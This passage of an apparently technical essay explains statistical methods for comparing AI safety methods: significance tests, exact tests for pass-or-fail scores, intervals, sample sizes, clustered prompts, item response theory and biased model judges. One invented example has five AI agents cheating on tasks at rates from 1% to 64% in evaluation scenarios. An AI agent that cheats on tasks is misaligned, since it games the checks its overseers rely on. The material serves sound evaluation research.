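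Choosing the score with the lowest p-values can therefore make an evaluation worse, because a score can get low p-values by picking up any stable difference between the methods, including one in length, tone or formatting. Discriminative power is useful for choosing among scores that already have some evidence of validity. One way to get that evidence is to show people two outputs, ask which is better, and count how often the score ranks them the same way, as Sakai describes for search. For harm scores, the pairs should include long refusals and short harmful answers, so that the longer output is the less harmful one.

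### Five tests for paired scores

Discriminative power depends on the significance test as well as on the score. Urbano and colleagues cite a survey in which about 65% of the search papers that tested significance used the t-test and about 25% the Wilcoxon test. All five of the usual tests start from the difference between two systems on each topic:

- The t-test divides the average difference by its standard error and compares the result with a standard distribution.
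- The permutation test flips the sign of each difference at random, many times over, and counts how often the average is at least as far from zero as the observed one.
- The bootstrap test draws differences with replacement, after shifting them so that they average zero.
- The Wilcoxon test ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs, and compares the rank totals of the positive and negative ones.
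- The sign test counts only how many differences are positive and how many are negative.

A good test raises false alarms at the stated rate, so at a significance level of 0.05 it should call 5% of truly equal pairs different. Researchers can't check this with old TREC results because nobody knows which of the real systems are truly equal, so Urbano and colleagues simulated results. They took pairs of TREC systems and fitted a statistical model to each pair's scores, including how the two systems' scores on the same topic are related. They then used the model to generate scores on new, random topics. To make two systems truly equal, they gave both the same overall distribution of scores. They computed more than 500 million p-values for sets of 25, 50 and 100 topics.

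The t-test and the permutation test kept their false alarm rates very close to 5%. With 50 topics, the bootstrap test's rate was 5.9%. Most of that excess is expected, because resampling a small set slightly underestimates the true variation. Sakai's version divides by the standard error in each draw, which should correct for most of this. The Wilcoxon and sign tests gave too many false alarms, and their rates rose with more topics. When the systems really differed, the sign test detected fewer of the differences than the other four tests, which performed about equally well. Urbano and colleagues recommended the t-test for comparing averages and the permutation test for other statistics.

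Parapar, Losada and colleagues had also used simulation in *Using Score Distributions to Compare Statistical Significance Tests for Information Retrieval Evaluation*, but reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They recommended the Wilcoxon and sign tests, which detected more real differences than the other three tests.

| Test | False alarms in Urbano and colleagues (average precision) | False alarms in Parapar and colleagues |
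|---|---|---|
| t-test | About 5% | Below 5% |
| Permutation | About 5% | About 5% |
| Bootstrap | Above 5%, improving with more topics | Far below 5% |
| Wilcoxon | Above 5%, worsening with more topics | About 5% |
| Sign | Above 5%, worsening with more topics | Below 5% |

### Why the simulations disagree

Parapar and colleagues kept the topics fixed and simulated new search results. For each system and topic, they modelled the scores that the system gave to relevant and irrelevant documents. They then drew two result lists from the same model and treated them as the output of two equal systems. Because both lists come from the same model, their differences in performance are symmetric around zero, which is what the Wilcoxon test assumes.

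Urbano and colleagues required only that the two systems have the same scores overall, so one system could still be slightly better on most topics and much worse on a few. Suppose that, on a harm scale from 0 to 100, method A scores one point lower than method B on 90 prompts and nine points higher on the other 10. Their average harm is identical, and the t-test gives a p-value of 1. With 90 wins against 10, the sign test gives a p-value near zero, and so does the Wilcoxon test. Those two results are false positives if the goal is to compare average harm.

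Parapar and colleagues later suggested another explanation, that the distributions Urbano's team had chosen for its models favored the t-test. Urbano, Corsi and Hanjalic (2021) rechecked the simulated data in *How do Metric Score Distributions affect the Type I Error Rate* and found that the choice of score distribution made little difference, but that it mattered whether the model allowed lopsided differences between the systems. With the one type of model that did, the Wilcoxon test's false alarm rate for average precision was about 15%, while the t-test's stayed close to 5%. Real TREC results also contain such differences, to a degree that varies with the score.

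The designs also differ in how one system improves on another. Parapar and colleagues raised the scores of relevant documents on every topic, which tends to produce a broad and fairly consistent improvement and probably helps tests that count or rank wins. Theodorakopoulos (2022), in *Exploring Copula-Based Models for the Stochastic Simulation of Information Retrieval Evaluation Data*, reports the objection that real systems often improve on only some topics. Parapar and colleagues had defended their design by noting that chance still made the improved system worse on some topics.

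The design of Urbano and colleagues suits a comparison of alignment methods better than drawing two lists from one system on fixed topics, which resembles sampling two sets of answers from one model to the same prompts. A claim that method A is safer than method B is usually about new prompts and two models that may fail on different ones. Lopsided differences are also likely in safety data, since a method may make a model slightly more careful on nearly all requests but fail badly on one kind.

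The evidence for the t-test is still less complete for harm grades than for search scores. Theodorakopoulos, whose thesis Urbano supervised, tested the models against real TREC data and found that they fit moderately well, except when many topics scored zero. Harm grades are often mostly zeros. With a few dozen prompts and few non-zero differences, the permutation test is safer because it doesn't rely on the average following a bell curve.

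### Significant results that point the wrong way

A test can correctly reject the null hypothesis that two methods are equally harmful and still lead a researcher to rank them in the wrong order. This happens when B is more harmful than A, but an unlucky set of prompts makes A look significantly worse. Statisticians call this a Type III error, or an error of sign.

Urbano and colleagues measured how often a test finds a significant difference in the wrong direction. With 50 topics and a true gap of 0.01 in average precision, the t-test found a significant difference in 9.5% of comparisons. The difference was significant but in the wrong direction in 0.7% of all comparisons. These errors made up 7.3% of the significant results, which are the ones researchers are most likely to publish.

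The risk that a significant result puts the wrong method ahead depends strongly on the true gap. For A and B, with a true gap of 4 points and 100 prompts, a normal approximation puts that risk below 1 in 200 significant results. If the true gap were only 1 point and the methods still differed on about 12 prompts in 100, the risk would be about 1 in 5. A significant result would also greatly exaggerate that 1-point gap, because the measured gap on 100 prompts has to be about 7 points to be significant. So when two methods are nearly identical, a surprisingly large and significant gap is weak evidence even of which one is better.

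### The exact test for pass-or-fail scores

The disagreement over tests largely disappears when each answer either passes or fails. Every non-zero difference then has the same size, so ranking the differences gives no more information than counting how many favor each method. The sign test, the permutation test and the Wilcoxon test therefore all give the same p-value when computed exactly. This calculation is usually called McNemar's exact test.

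It uses only the discordant prompts, the ones on which exactly one method fails. As *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a comparison of Yiddish language models, explains, each discordant prompt is like the toss of a fair coin if neither method is better. With 8 failures by B alone and 4 by A alone, the p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as 8 to 4, in either direction, in 12 tosses:

$$p = 2 \times \frac{495 + 220 + 66 + 12 + 1}{4096} = 0.39$$

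The numbers in the fraction are how many of the 4,096 possible sequences give 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 heads. The result leaves the order of A and B open, as did the 95% interval, which included zero. It also doesn't show that the methods are equally safe, since A is in fact ahead by 4 points.

With 12 discordant prompts, a 9 to 3 split gives a p-value of 0.15 and a 10 to 2 split gives 0.04, so one mistake by the judge could change whether the result is significant. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), which uses the exact test to compare models on medical questions, warns that a significant comparison can rest on a few items. With five or fewer discordant prompts, no result can be significant at the 0.05 level, because even a 5 to 0 split has a p-value of 0.06. A paper should therefore report both discordant counts alongside the two failure rates.

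Many researchers instead check whether the normal interval, the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, includes zero. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) does this with 100 questions per comparison. This check can be badly wrong when the two methods get different results on only a few prompts. If B alone fails on 4 of 100 prompts and A alone fails on none, the interval runs from 0.2 to 7.8 points, so the gap looks significant. But the exact p-value is 0.125, the chance that four coin tosses all land the same way.

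The exact test misses some real differences because it is usually stricter than the 0.05 level requires. The counts are whole numbers, so its false alarm rate can seldom be exactly 5%, and with 12 discordant prompts it is only 3.9%. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports simulations in which a test should have detected a real difference 80% of the time. The exact test fell about 3 percentage points short of that target, while McNemar's approximate test and the mid-p test both came within about 1 point. The mid-p test is a compromise that counts only half the probability of the observed split. For 8 against 4, it gives a p-value of 0.27.

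A loss of 3 points is small enough to accept for protection against results like 4 to 0. The software library *evalci* (2026) uses the exact test when there are fewer than 25 discordant prompts and an approximation when there are more, which is a sensible default. At the rates in the example, getting 25 discordant prompts would take a little over 200 prompts in total.

### Intervals for a single failure rate

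The same problem affects the error bars on each method's failure rate. Most rely on the central limit theorem, which states that the average of many independent observations roughly follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against relying on it with fewer than a few hundred items. In their simulated evaluations of 100 items, with true success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time.

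The shortfall of 2.5 points is an average over all possible rates, and the interval does worst near 0 and 1, where safety results often lie. If a model fails on 2% of prompts, about 13% of all sets of 100 prompts will contain no failures. For these sets, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point at 0%. For this model, the supposed 95% interval contains the true rate only about 87% of the time.

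Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. The Wilson interval contains every long-run rate that the observed result would not rule out, using the standard error that each candidate rate implies. With observed failure rate $\bar{s}$, $n$ items and $z = 1.96$, its limits are

$$\frac{\bar{s} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

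| Failures on 100 prompts | Normal interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.7% |
| 2 | −0.7% to 4.7% | 0.6% to 7.0% |
| 10 | 4.1% to 15.9% | 5.5% to 17.4% |

The Bayesian interval starts from the assumption that every failure rate is equally likely and updates it with the results. After no failures in 100 prompts, its upper limit is 3.6%, almost the same as Wilson's. Bowyer and colleagues advise against the Clopper-Pearson interval, an older exact method, because its intervals are usually wider than necessary. They also found that bootstrap intervals contained the true rate too rarely on small sets. Bootstrapping cannot help when a set has no failures, because every resample has none either.

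Ordinary confidence intervals have worked better in search research. Soboroff (2014) tested standard and bootstrap intervals on several TREC and NTCIR collections and found that both contained the true average about as often as they should, except when retrieval performance was abysmal. This exception is consistent with the other results, because those scores are close to zero, as are the failure rates of well-trained models.

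The Wilson interval and the exact test both treat a group of rewordings of the same item as independent items. Bowyer and colleagues found that Miller's correction for groups also gave intervals with the wrong coverage on small datasets. They favor a Bayesian model in which each group has its own success rate. A simpler option for a small evaluation is to average the scores within each group and run a permutation test on the averages, so that ten rewordings count as one item.

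## Deciding how many items to use

With 100 prompts, no sound significance test can establish which of methods A and B ranks higher, so a researcher who wants an answer will probably need more prompts. Search researchers have argued for fifty years about how many topics are enough, recommending anywhere from 25 to more than 1,000. Differences in the size of the gap that each number of topics can detect explain much of the disagreement.

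### The advice from search research

In 1976 Spärck Jones and van Rijsbergen published figures of 75, 250 and 1,000 requests, in slightly milder terms than in their report of the year before. In the 1975 version, which Sakai (2015) quotes in *Topic set size design*, fewer than 75 requests "are of no real value" and 250 are "minimally acceptable". In the 1976 text, 250 are "usually acceptable". The two researchers wanted more than 1,000 for some purposes, partly because real collections are large. In 1979 Spärck Jones and Gilbert doubted whether anyone could collect 1,000 requests and considered 500 instead.

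TREC settled on 50 topics a year. In 2000, Buckley and Voorhees reported experiments in *Evaluating Evaluation Measure Stability* that supported the rule of thumb that a good experiment needs at least 25 queries and that 50 is better. In 2008, William Webber, Alistair Moffat and Justin Zobel proposed adding topics one at a time until a comparison had enough statistical power, and concluded that it takes about 150 topics to distinguish TREC systems reliably. Sakai later argued for 200 or more.

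In *Principles for Robust Evaluation Infrastructure*, Zobel, Webber and colleagues (2011) acknowledged that their call for larger topic sets seemed to contradict well-known papers that had found 25 or 200 topics sufficient. They noted that the major search companies test on several thousand queries, presumably for good statistical reasons. They thought 50-topic collections may have held back research, because nobody could demonstrate small but consistent improvements on them.

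Roitero (2020), in *Cheap IR Evaluation*, attributes the conflicting numbers to how similar the compared systems were. Separating similar systems takes more topics, and the earlier studies compared systems that were further apart.

### The sample-size formula

The power of a test is the probability that it gives a significant result when there is a true gap of a stated size. By convention, researchers plan for 80% power at a significance level of 0.05. For paired differences, Sakai gives an approximation that amounts to

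$$n \approx \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} + \frac{z_{\alpha/2}^2}{2}$$

where $\delta$ is the true gap and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the differences between the two methods on single items. At the conventional settings, $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.960 and $z_{\beta}$ is 0.842, so the formula becomes $7.85\,\sigma^2/\delta^2 + 1.9$.

For average precision on news searches, Sakai's variance estimates imply a $\sigma$ of about 0.31. With that value, the formula can be turned round to find the smallest gap that each recommended number of topics would detect with 80% power:

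| Topics | Recommendation | Detectable gap in MAP |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | Buckley and Voorhees: the minimum | 18 points |
| 50 | Buckley and Voorhees: better | 12 points |
| 75 | Spärck Jones and van Rijsbergen: fewer are of little use | 10 points |
| 150 | Webber, Moffat and Zobel | 7 points |
| 200 | Sakai | 6 points |
| 250 | Spärck Jones and van Rijsbergen: usually acceptable | 5.5 points |
| 1,000 | Spärck Jones and van Rijsbergen: sometimes needed | 2.7 points |

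These gaps are probably somewhat too large. Sakai estimated the variance of the difference between two systems by doubling the variance of a single system's scores, without accounting for how much of the variation in topic difficulty cancels out when both systems face the same topics. He deliberately chose to err on the side of too many topics.

Buckley and Voorhees also used a less strict criterion, because they counted reversals instead of significant differences. With Sakai's $\sigma$, detecting a true gap of 5 points with 80% power requires about 300 topics, but a 95% chance that the better system scores higher requires only about 100.

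The same distinction matters for A and B. The variance of their paired differences is 0.1184 and the true gap is 0.04. For a 95% chance that A comes out ahead, the gap has to be 1.645 standard errors, which takes

$$n = \frac{1.645^2 \times 0.1184}{0.04^2} \approx 200$$

prompts. For 80% power the formula gives about 580. With 200 prompts, A would nearly always have the lower failure rate, but the difference would be significant only about 38% of the time. McNemar's exact test, which is stricter, raises the 580 to about 630.

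A developer who has to adopt one of the two methods, and loses little by choosing the slightly worse one, can manage with 200 prompts. Someone who wants to publish the claim that A is safer should plan for the larger number. A comparison that ignores the pairing needs far more prompts, about 1,030 per method for 80% power, because the variances of the two methods' scores then add (0.0900 + 0.1204).

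### Choosing the gap to plan for

A researcher has to put a value for $\delta$ into the formula before knowing the true gap. The gap measured in a pilot study is too noisy to use. Suppose that in a pilot on 100 prompts, B alone fails on 10 and A alone fails on 2. The measured gap is 8 points, and the formula gives a sample size of only about 140 prompts. Since the true gap is 4 points, an evaluation of that size would have a power of 28%. A better choice for $\delta$ is the smallest gap that would change a decision, such as which method to build on, although the evaluation may then miss smaller gaps.

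The pilot is more useful for estimating $\sigma$, which for pass-or-fail scores depends mainly on the share of discordant prompts. Even this estimate is rough. If 12 of 100 pilot prompts are discordant, the Wilson interval for the long-run share runs from 7% to 20%, so detecting a 4-point gap could take anywhere from about 340 to about 970 prompts. Sakai advises planning with one of the larger plausible variances.

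Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of prompts. The table keeps the share of discordant prompts at 12%, as in the running example, and changes only how they split:

| True gap | Only B fails / only A fails, per 100 | 95% chance of the right order | 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 10 / 2 | 50 | 140 |
| 4 points | 8 / 4 | 200 | 580 |
| 2 points | 7 / 5 | 810 | 2,350 |
| 1 point | 6.5 / 5.5 | 3,240 | 9,400 |

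An evaluation with a few hundred prompts can separate methods that are several points apart, but not methods 1 or 2 points apart. Adding prompts does not correct the judge's errors or reduce the differences between training runs.

### Rare failures and narrow improvements

If both methods improve until they fail a tenth as often, A on 1% of prompts and B on 1.4%, then B alone fails on 8 of every 1,000 prompts and A alone on 4, so 12 are discordant. A still has 29% fewer failures than B, but the number of prompts needed for 80% power rises from 580 to about 5,900. Either total would be expected to include about 70 discordant prompts. For a 95% chance of ranking the methods correctly, the expected number of discordant prompts is about 24, both before and after the improvement. When two thirds of the discordant prompts favor one method, these counts of 70 and 24 discordant prompts are a better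 guide than the total number of prompts.

Low failure rates make methods harder to rank only because they limit how large the gap between them can be. If A never failed and B failed on 4% of prompts, the gap would again be 4 points, but fewer than 200 prompts would give 80% power because no prompt would favor B. If A instead fails on 1 prompt in 1,000 and B on 3, and they never fail on the same prompt, two thirds of all sets of 100 prompts will contain no failure by either method.

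Zobel and colleagues also argue that small sets cannot properly test a technique that helps with only some queries. Suppose a new method differs from an old one only on requests in less common languages, which make up 5% of prompts. On 25% of those requests, the old method fails and the new one does not, while on 5% the reverse is true. The new method's failure rate is therefore 20 points lower in those languages, but only 1 point lower over all prompts. Detecting the difference takes about 1,170 prompts from the general mix, including about 58 in those languages, or about 53 prompts if the researcher tests only those languages. The smaller test supports a claim about those languages alone, which is probably the claim the researcher should be making.

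### Clustered items

The formula counts independent items. Many safety evaluations contain groups of similar items, for example prompts generated from one template with different crimes or names filled in. If method B fails on one of them and A doesn't, the same is likely to happen on the others. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the paired differences of two prompts from the same template. With $N$ prompts in groups of $m$, the number of independent prompts that would give the same precision is

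$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

If 100 prompts are made from 20 templates, five from each, and $\rho$ is 0.5, the denominator is 3, so the set is equivalent to about 33 independent prompts. Writing more versions of the same templates hardly helps. Fifty versions of each would give 1,000 prompts, equivalent to 39 independent ones, and no number of versions can raise that figure above 20/0.5, or 40. Matching 580 independent prompts at this correlation would take at least 290 templates.

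The denominator can be estimated from the results by averaging the paired differences within each template, multiplying the variance of these averages by $m$, and dividing by the variance of the single differences. The estimate should be close to 1 if the prompts are independent. If the variance is 0.1184 for single prompts and 0.071 for averages of five, the estimate is 3. With only 20 templates the estimate is rough, so a value near 1 doesn't prove that the prompts are independent.

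Repeated runs of one scenario form the same kind of group. A scenario can take days to build, but running it again takes only computing time, so evaluations of AI agents often have few scenarios and many runs. Evaluators can use the runs to estimate each scenario's failure rate precisely, but not to predict how the agents would compare on new scenarios.

### Two invented examples

Suppose five AI agents go through the same 25 scenarios, which test whether they cheat on tasks. Agent P cheats in 1% of runs, Q in 4%, R in 8%, S in 52% and T in 64%.

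The reliability of this order depends on how each agent's cheating is spread over the 25 scenarios. One scenario is 4% of the total, so Q's 4% could come entirely from one scenario in which it always cheats, and R's 8% from two. If Q's scenario is one of R's two, the agents differ in only one scenario, and the 4-point gap between them has a standard error of about 4 points. If each agent's cheating rate were constant across scenarios, with 40 runs per scenario, the standard error would be only 1.1 points and the order would be clear. The overall percentages are the same in both cases, so readers need the rate for each scenario.

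The large gaps don't depend on this. R and S are 44 points apart. Even if each agent always cheated in some scenarios and never in others, with no overlap between the two agents, the standard error would be about 13 points. Twenty-five scenarios are therefore enough to separate the three agents below 10% from the two above 50%, though not necessarily to order the agents within either group. (If the claim concerns only these 25 scenarios, the number of runs is what matters.)

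Suppose a researcher tests whether language models can judge research. Each model chooses the better research proposal in each of 90 pairs, and its score is the share of pairs on which it agrees with experts. The best of several models agrees on 54 pairs, or 60%.

The Wilson interval for this score runs from 49.7% to 69.5%, so the result doesn't establish that the model is better than guessing. The exact p-value against guessing is about 0.07, and even that overstates the evidence, because 60% was the highest of several scores. If five models had all guessed independently, at least one would have reached 54 of 90 correct answers about 17% of the time. Distinguishing a model that is right 60% of the time from one that guesses would take about 190 pairs for 80% power.

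If a newer model then agrees with the experts on only 43 of the same pairs, or 48%, that is too little evidence to conclude that it is a worse judge of research. The two models' scores are 12 points apart, but if the models differ in correctness on 40% of the pairs, 90 pairs are only enough to reliably detect a gap of about 18 points or more. The newer model's score is also not significantly worse than the 50% expected from guessing. To be significantly worse, it would have to agree with the experts on at most 35 pairs (39%).

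### Choosing items instead of adding them

Some items are better than others at showing which system is better, so a small, well-chosen set might rank systems as well as a large one. Guiver and colleagues tested this on 96 runs from the eighth TREC. For each possible number of topics, they searched for the subset whose average scores correlated best with the averages over all 50 topics, and for the subset that correlated worst. The best subset reached a correlation of 0.95 with 6 topics. A random subset needed 22 topics to do as well, and the worst subset needed 41.

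Combining the best individual topics did not produce the best subsets. Some topics appeared repeatedly in the worst subsets, but good topics seemed to complement one another. The best set of 9 topics and the best set of 10 had no topic in common. Guiver and colleagues suggested that topics to leave out might be easier to identify than topics to keep.

In *Fewer Topics?*, Roitero, Culpepper and colleagues repeated the search on larger collections, including one with 1,153 topics. They again found good small subsets, which were even better relative to the size of the collection, but the bad subsets were far worse than before. One subset of 250 topics mostly reversed the full ranking of the 26 runs, with a tau of −0.68. In two of the collections, the best and worst subsets of 100 topics shared about 40 topics, so adding different groups of 60 to the same 40 can produce almost opposite rankings.

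Random sampling would not produce such a subset, since even the worst 1% of random subsets of 250 topics had an average tau of about 0.75. The result is more worrying when someone chooses the items after seeing the scores. In the set of 100 prompts that matches the long-run rates of A and B, removing five of the eight prompts on which only B fails puts B ahead on the remaining 95. A researcher could find a reason to exclude five prompts, such as ambiguous wording, without meaning to favor either method. Researchers should therefore set any exclusion rules before seeing which method the exclusions would help.

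Significance tests also have less power on a well-chosen subset than on the full set. Roitero and colleagues found that tests on the best subsets missed some differences that were significant on the full set of topics, though they missed fewer than tests on random subsets did.

### Item response theory

Guiver and colleagues searched through combinations of topics. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, instead estimates how informative each item is. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, applied it to six safety benchmarks. In the version they used, the probability that a model with safety level $\theta$ responds safely to an item is

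$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

An item's difficulty $b$ is the safety level at which a model passes half the time. Its discrimination $a$ determines how steeply the probability of passing rises around that level. If an item has a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 2, models with safety levels of 0 and 2 pass it 12% and 88% of the time, so a single answer is good evidence of which model gave it. With a discrimination of 0.5, they pass 38% and 62% of the time, so a single answer is weaker evidence.

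The Fisher information of an item, $a^2P(1-P)$, measures how much an answer to it narrows down $\theta$. For a model with a safety level of 1, the first item's information is 1 and the second's is 0.0625, so one answer to the first gives as much information as 16 answers to items like the second. An item that a model is almost certain to pass gives almost no information about that model, whatever the item's discrimination.

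Spagliardi and colleagues first estimated $a$ and $b$ for every item from the results of dozens of models. They then tested each new model adaptively. They started with a guess at its safety level, gave it the item with the most information at that level, updated the guess from its response, and repeated these steps. They also built fixed subsets of items, which are the same for every model.

To check the rankings, they held out 10 models at random, estimated the item parameters from the others, and ranked the 10 on a few items. They compared this ranking with the one from the full benchmark, using Spearman's rank correlation, which like tau runs from −1 to 1, and averaged the results over at least 70 random splits:

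| Benchmark | All items | Items used | Adaptive choice | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 38 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| SimpleSafetyTest | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

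On AIR-Bench 2024, a large set of harmful requests, six adaptively chosen items did about as well as about 30 random ones, but random subsets caught up at about 50 items. Spagliardi and colleagues explain that the adaptive method soon uses up the benchmark's limited number of highly discriminating items. On HarmBench, random selection did as well from the start, and on SafetyBench it did clearly better with larger subsets. A researcher who can run a few hundred items may therefore gain little from choosing them adaptively.

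Item response theory also spreads out models that score close to 100%. On the Anthropic Red Team benchmark, 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95, yet their estimated safety levels ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. The safest models are still hard to tell apart, because they differ by only a few failures. On a hypothetical test of 1,000 identical items with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1, a model with a safety level of 3 would pass 95% of the items, and its estimated level would have a standard error of 0.15. A model with a level of 6 would pass 99.75%, with a standard error of 0.64.

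### Chosen subsets and new methods

Finding the best subset requires scoring every item, so it saves no work on the systems used to find it. The subset is useful only if it also ranks other systems well. Guiver and colleagues split their 96 runs in half, chose topics using one half and tested them on the other. The chosen subsets did worse on the new runs than on the ones used to select them, but in almost all cases they still beat the average random subset. However, the halves were not fully separate, because variants of the same search system could end up in both.

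Stephen Robertson ran a harder test in 2011, applying subsets chosen on TREC runs to different configurations of a single search system, Terrier. He extended this work in 2013 with Andrea Berto and Stefano Mizzaro. According to Roitero's summary, they found that the single best subset might not carry over to a new population of systems, although some of the runners-up could under certain conditions. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to pick prompts by testing today's alignment methods and then use them for next year's, because there is no way to tell in advance which runner-up will work.

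Spagliardi and colleagues tested their method on 10 models held out at random from the same group as the others, which is closer to Guiver's split than to Robertson's. They warn that item parameters are specific to the models that produced them. An item that separates models from different companies may not separate two fine-tuned versions of one model. Their method also assigns each model a single safety level, while Stewart and colleagues found three distinct traits within HarmBench alone. A subset chosen for its fit to one overall level could leave out most of the items on which a new method differs.

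Their criterion for a good ranking, a Spearman correlation of 0.90, is also lenient. If the first of ten models swaps places with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, the Spearman correlation is still 0.94, and Kendall's tau is 0.78. A subset that meets this criterion is good enough to separate safe models from unsafe ones, but a paper on alignment methods usually has to rank adjacent methods correctly.

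In *Intelligent Topic Selection for Low-Cost Information Retrieval Evaluation*, Kutlu, Elsayed and Lease (2017) trained a program on older test collections to pick topics. The program used the lists of documents that the systems returned rather than the topics' scores, so it could pick topics before assessors judged any of those documents. On two TREC collections this consistently beat random choice, especially when the number of topics was small. Researchers comparing alignment methods could use a simple version of this by generating answers to many prompts and sending raters only the prompts on which the methods' answers differ in substance. Prompts that both methods plainly refuse count as ties and have to stay in the total, or the gap between the methods will look larger than it is.

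Before relying on a chosen subset, a researcher can test it on existing results. The researcher leaves out a whole family of models, such as all those fine-tuned from one base model, and chooses the items using the rest. They then rank the family on the chosen items and compare this order with the order on items outside the subset, so that no item counts toward both rankings. They repeat the comparison with many random subsets of the same size. If the chosen items aren't clearly better than the random ones at ranking pairs of models that are only a few points apart, random items are the better choice because they give an unbiased estimate of the gap.

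## Deciding how many raters or judges to use

Adding prompts doesn't correct a rater's mistakes, so a researcher also has to decide how many people or models should score the answers. Search researchers faced this problem early, because people often disagree about which documents are relevant. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (Voorhees, 1998) found that these disagreements hardly affected the ranking of the search systems.

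### Search rankings under different assessors

Voorhees's experiment involved 14 people and used 48 topics from the fourth TREC. For each topic, one assessor had already judged the documents, and two others then judged a sample of up to 200 that the first had marked relevant and 200 that the first had marked irrelevant. Voorhees measured the overlap between two assessors by dividing the number of documents that both called relevant by the number that at least one did. The overlap was between 0.42 and 0.49, so the two assessors disagreed about more than half of the documents that either considered relevant.

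Voorhees had judgments from three assessors for each of 48 topics. Choosing one assessor per topic gives a complete set of judgments, so there were $3^{48}$ possible sets. She ranked the systems by MAP under many of these sets and compared the rankings. NIST gives the mean Kendall's tau as 0.938, so about 3% of system pairs changed order. The results were similar for other topics, scores and types of assessor.

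However, the type of assessor can matter. In 2008, Bailey and colleagues compared three groups of assessors. Two groups of subject experts ranked the systems similarly, although only one knew the document collection closely. The third group, who had entered systems in the evaluation and weren't subject experts, produced a different ranking.

TREC also spreads its topics over many assessors. In any one set of judgments, the average assessor in Voorhees's experiment accounted for only three or four of the 48 topics, so one person's preferences had little effect on the averages. A small safety evaluation usually uses the same judge for every prompt, so that judge's preferences affect the whole comparison.

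### Severity and favoritism

A severe rater marks more answers as harmful whichever method they come from, which raises every method's failure rate but usually doesn't change the methods' ranking. A rater who favors one method makes different mistakes on different methods, which can change the ranking.

For pass-or-fail scores, suppose a judge wrongly flags a share $a$ of harmless answers and misses a share $m$ of harmful ones. If a method's true failure rate is $f$, its measured rate is

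$$f(1-m) + (1-f)\,a = a + f\,(1-a-m)$$

If $a$ and $m$ are the same for both methods, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by $1-a-m$. The order survives as long as the two error rates add up to less than 1. In the running example, four judges would give these long-run results:

| Judge's mistakes | A fails | B fails | Prompts for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 14.0% | 580 |
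| Flags 5% of harmless answers from both | 14.5% | 18.3% | 1,040 |
| Misses 44% of harmful answers from both | 5.6% | 7.8% | 1,510 |
| Flags 5% of harmless answers from A only | 14.5% | 14.0% | Wrong order |

The second and third judges rank the methods correctly but need far more prompts, because their mistakes shrink the measured gap between the methods and add noise. The figures assume that mistakes on the two answers to a prompt are independent. The fourth judge makes fewer mistakes than the second, but all of its mistakes count against A.

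*A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024) found that human assessors judged search results more strictly than a model did, but the two sets of judgments ranked 77 runs from 19 teams in much the same order.

A researcher can look for favoritism by having people check the judge's verdicts separately for each method. High overall accuracy does not rule out favoritism, since the fourth judge in the table favors one method but is right on more than 97% of answers. The check can take more than 100 labels per method. If the judge wrongly flags 5 of 100 harmless answers from A and none of 100 from B, an exact test on the two counts gives a p-value of 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 cutoff.

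### New systems and old judgments

A collection's judgments can also come to favor some systems because developers keep building on whatever scores well on it. Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* by repeating Voorhees's experiment on a popular collection from TREC 2019. The collection has 43 topics and four grades of relevance, and it gives assessors only a short query, without the longer description that older topics had. Eight retrieval researchers made the new judgments, two for each topic.

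The raters often disagreed about what the user wanted. For a query about types of speech disorder in cerebral palsy, one rater imagined the user as a patient's sibling, and the other imagined someone with medical knowledge. Their average overlap on the four grades was only 0.15. Even so, the ranking from mixed old and new judgments had a mean tau of 0.897 with the official ranking, and the ranking from new judgments alone had a mean tau of 0.879.

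The systems that moved most were built on large language models or trained on their output. Runs that used GPT-4o to reorder keyword search results fell significantly, while RankZephyr, a smaller model trained on the output of larger ones, often rose. Parry and colleagues suspected that some newer systems had adapted to the original assessors' opinions. The evidence for this is mixed, because they thought GPT-4o's fall most likely came from its sensitivity to the order of the documents it received.

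They also treated the new annotators as search systems, ranking documents by the annotators' average grades and scoring the ranking against the official judgments. The ranking had an nDCG of 0.81 over the first ten documents. The best systems already score between 0.78 and 0.80, so further gains on this collection may reflect agreement with the original assessors more than better search.

The same can happen to an alignment method if its developers use one judge's scores to choose training data or settings and then use that judge for the final comparison. Testing on new prompts would not remove the advantage. A judge that was not used in development is a better choice for the final comparison, ideally with human labels on a sample of the answers.

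### Twelve wordings of one judge prompt

Changing the wording of a model judge's prompt can change its verdicts. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 prompts with the same definition of harm. The prompts differed in whether they told the judge to break an answer into separate claims or give one overall assessment, and in whether they described the judge as a safety expert. Each of the four combinations came in three wordings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used all 12 prompts to judge the same answers from six models to 400 HarmBench requests.

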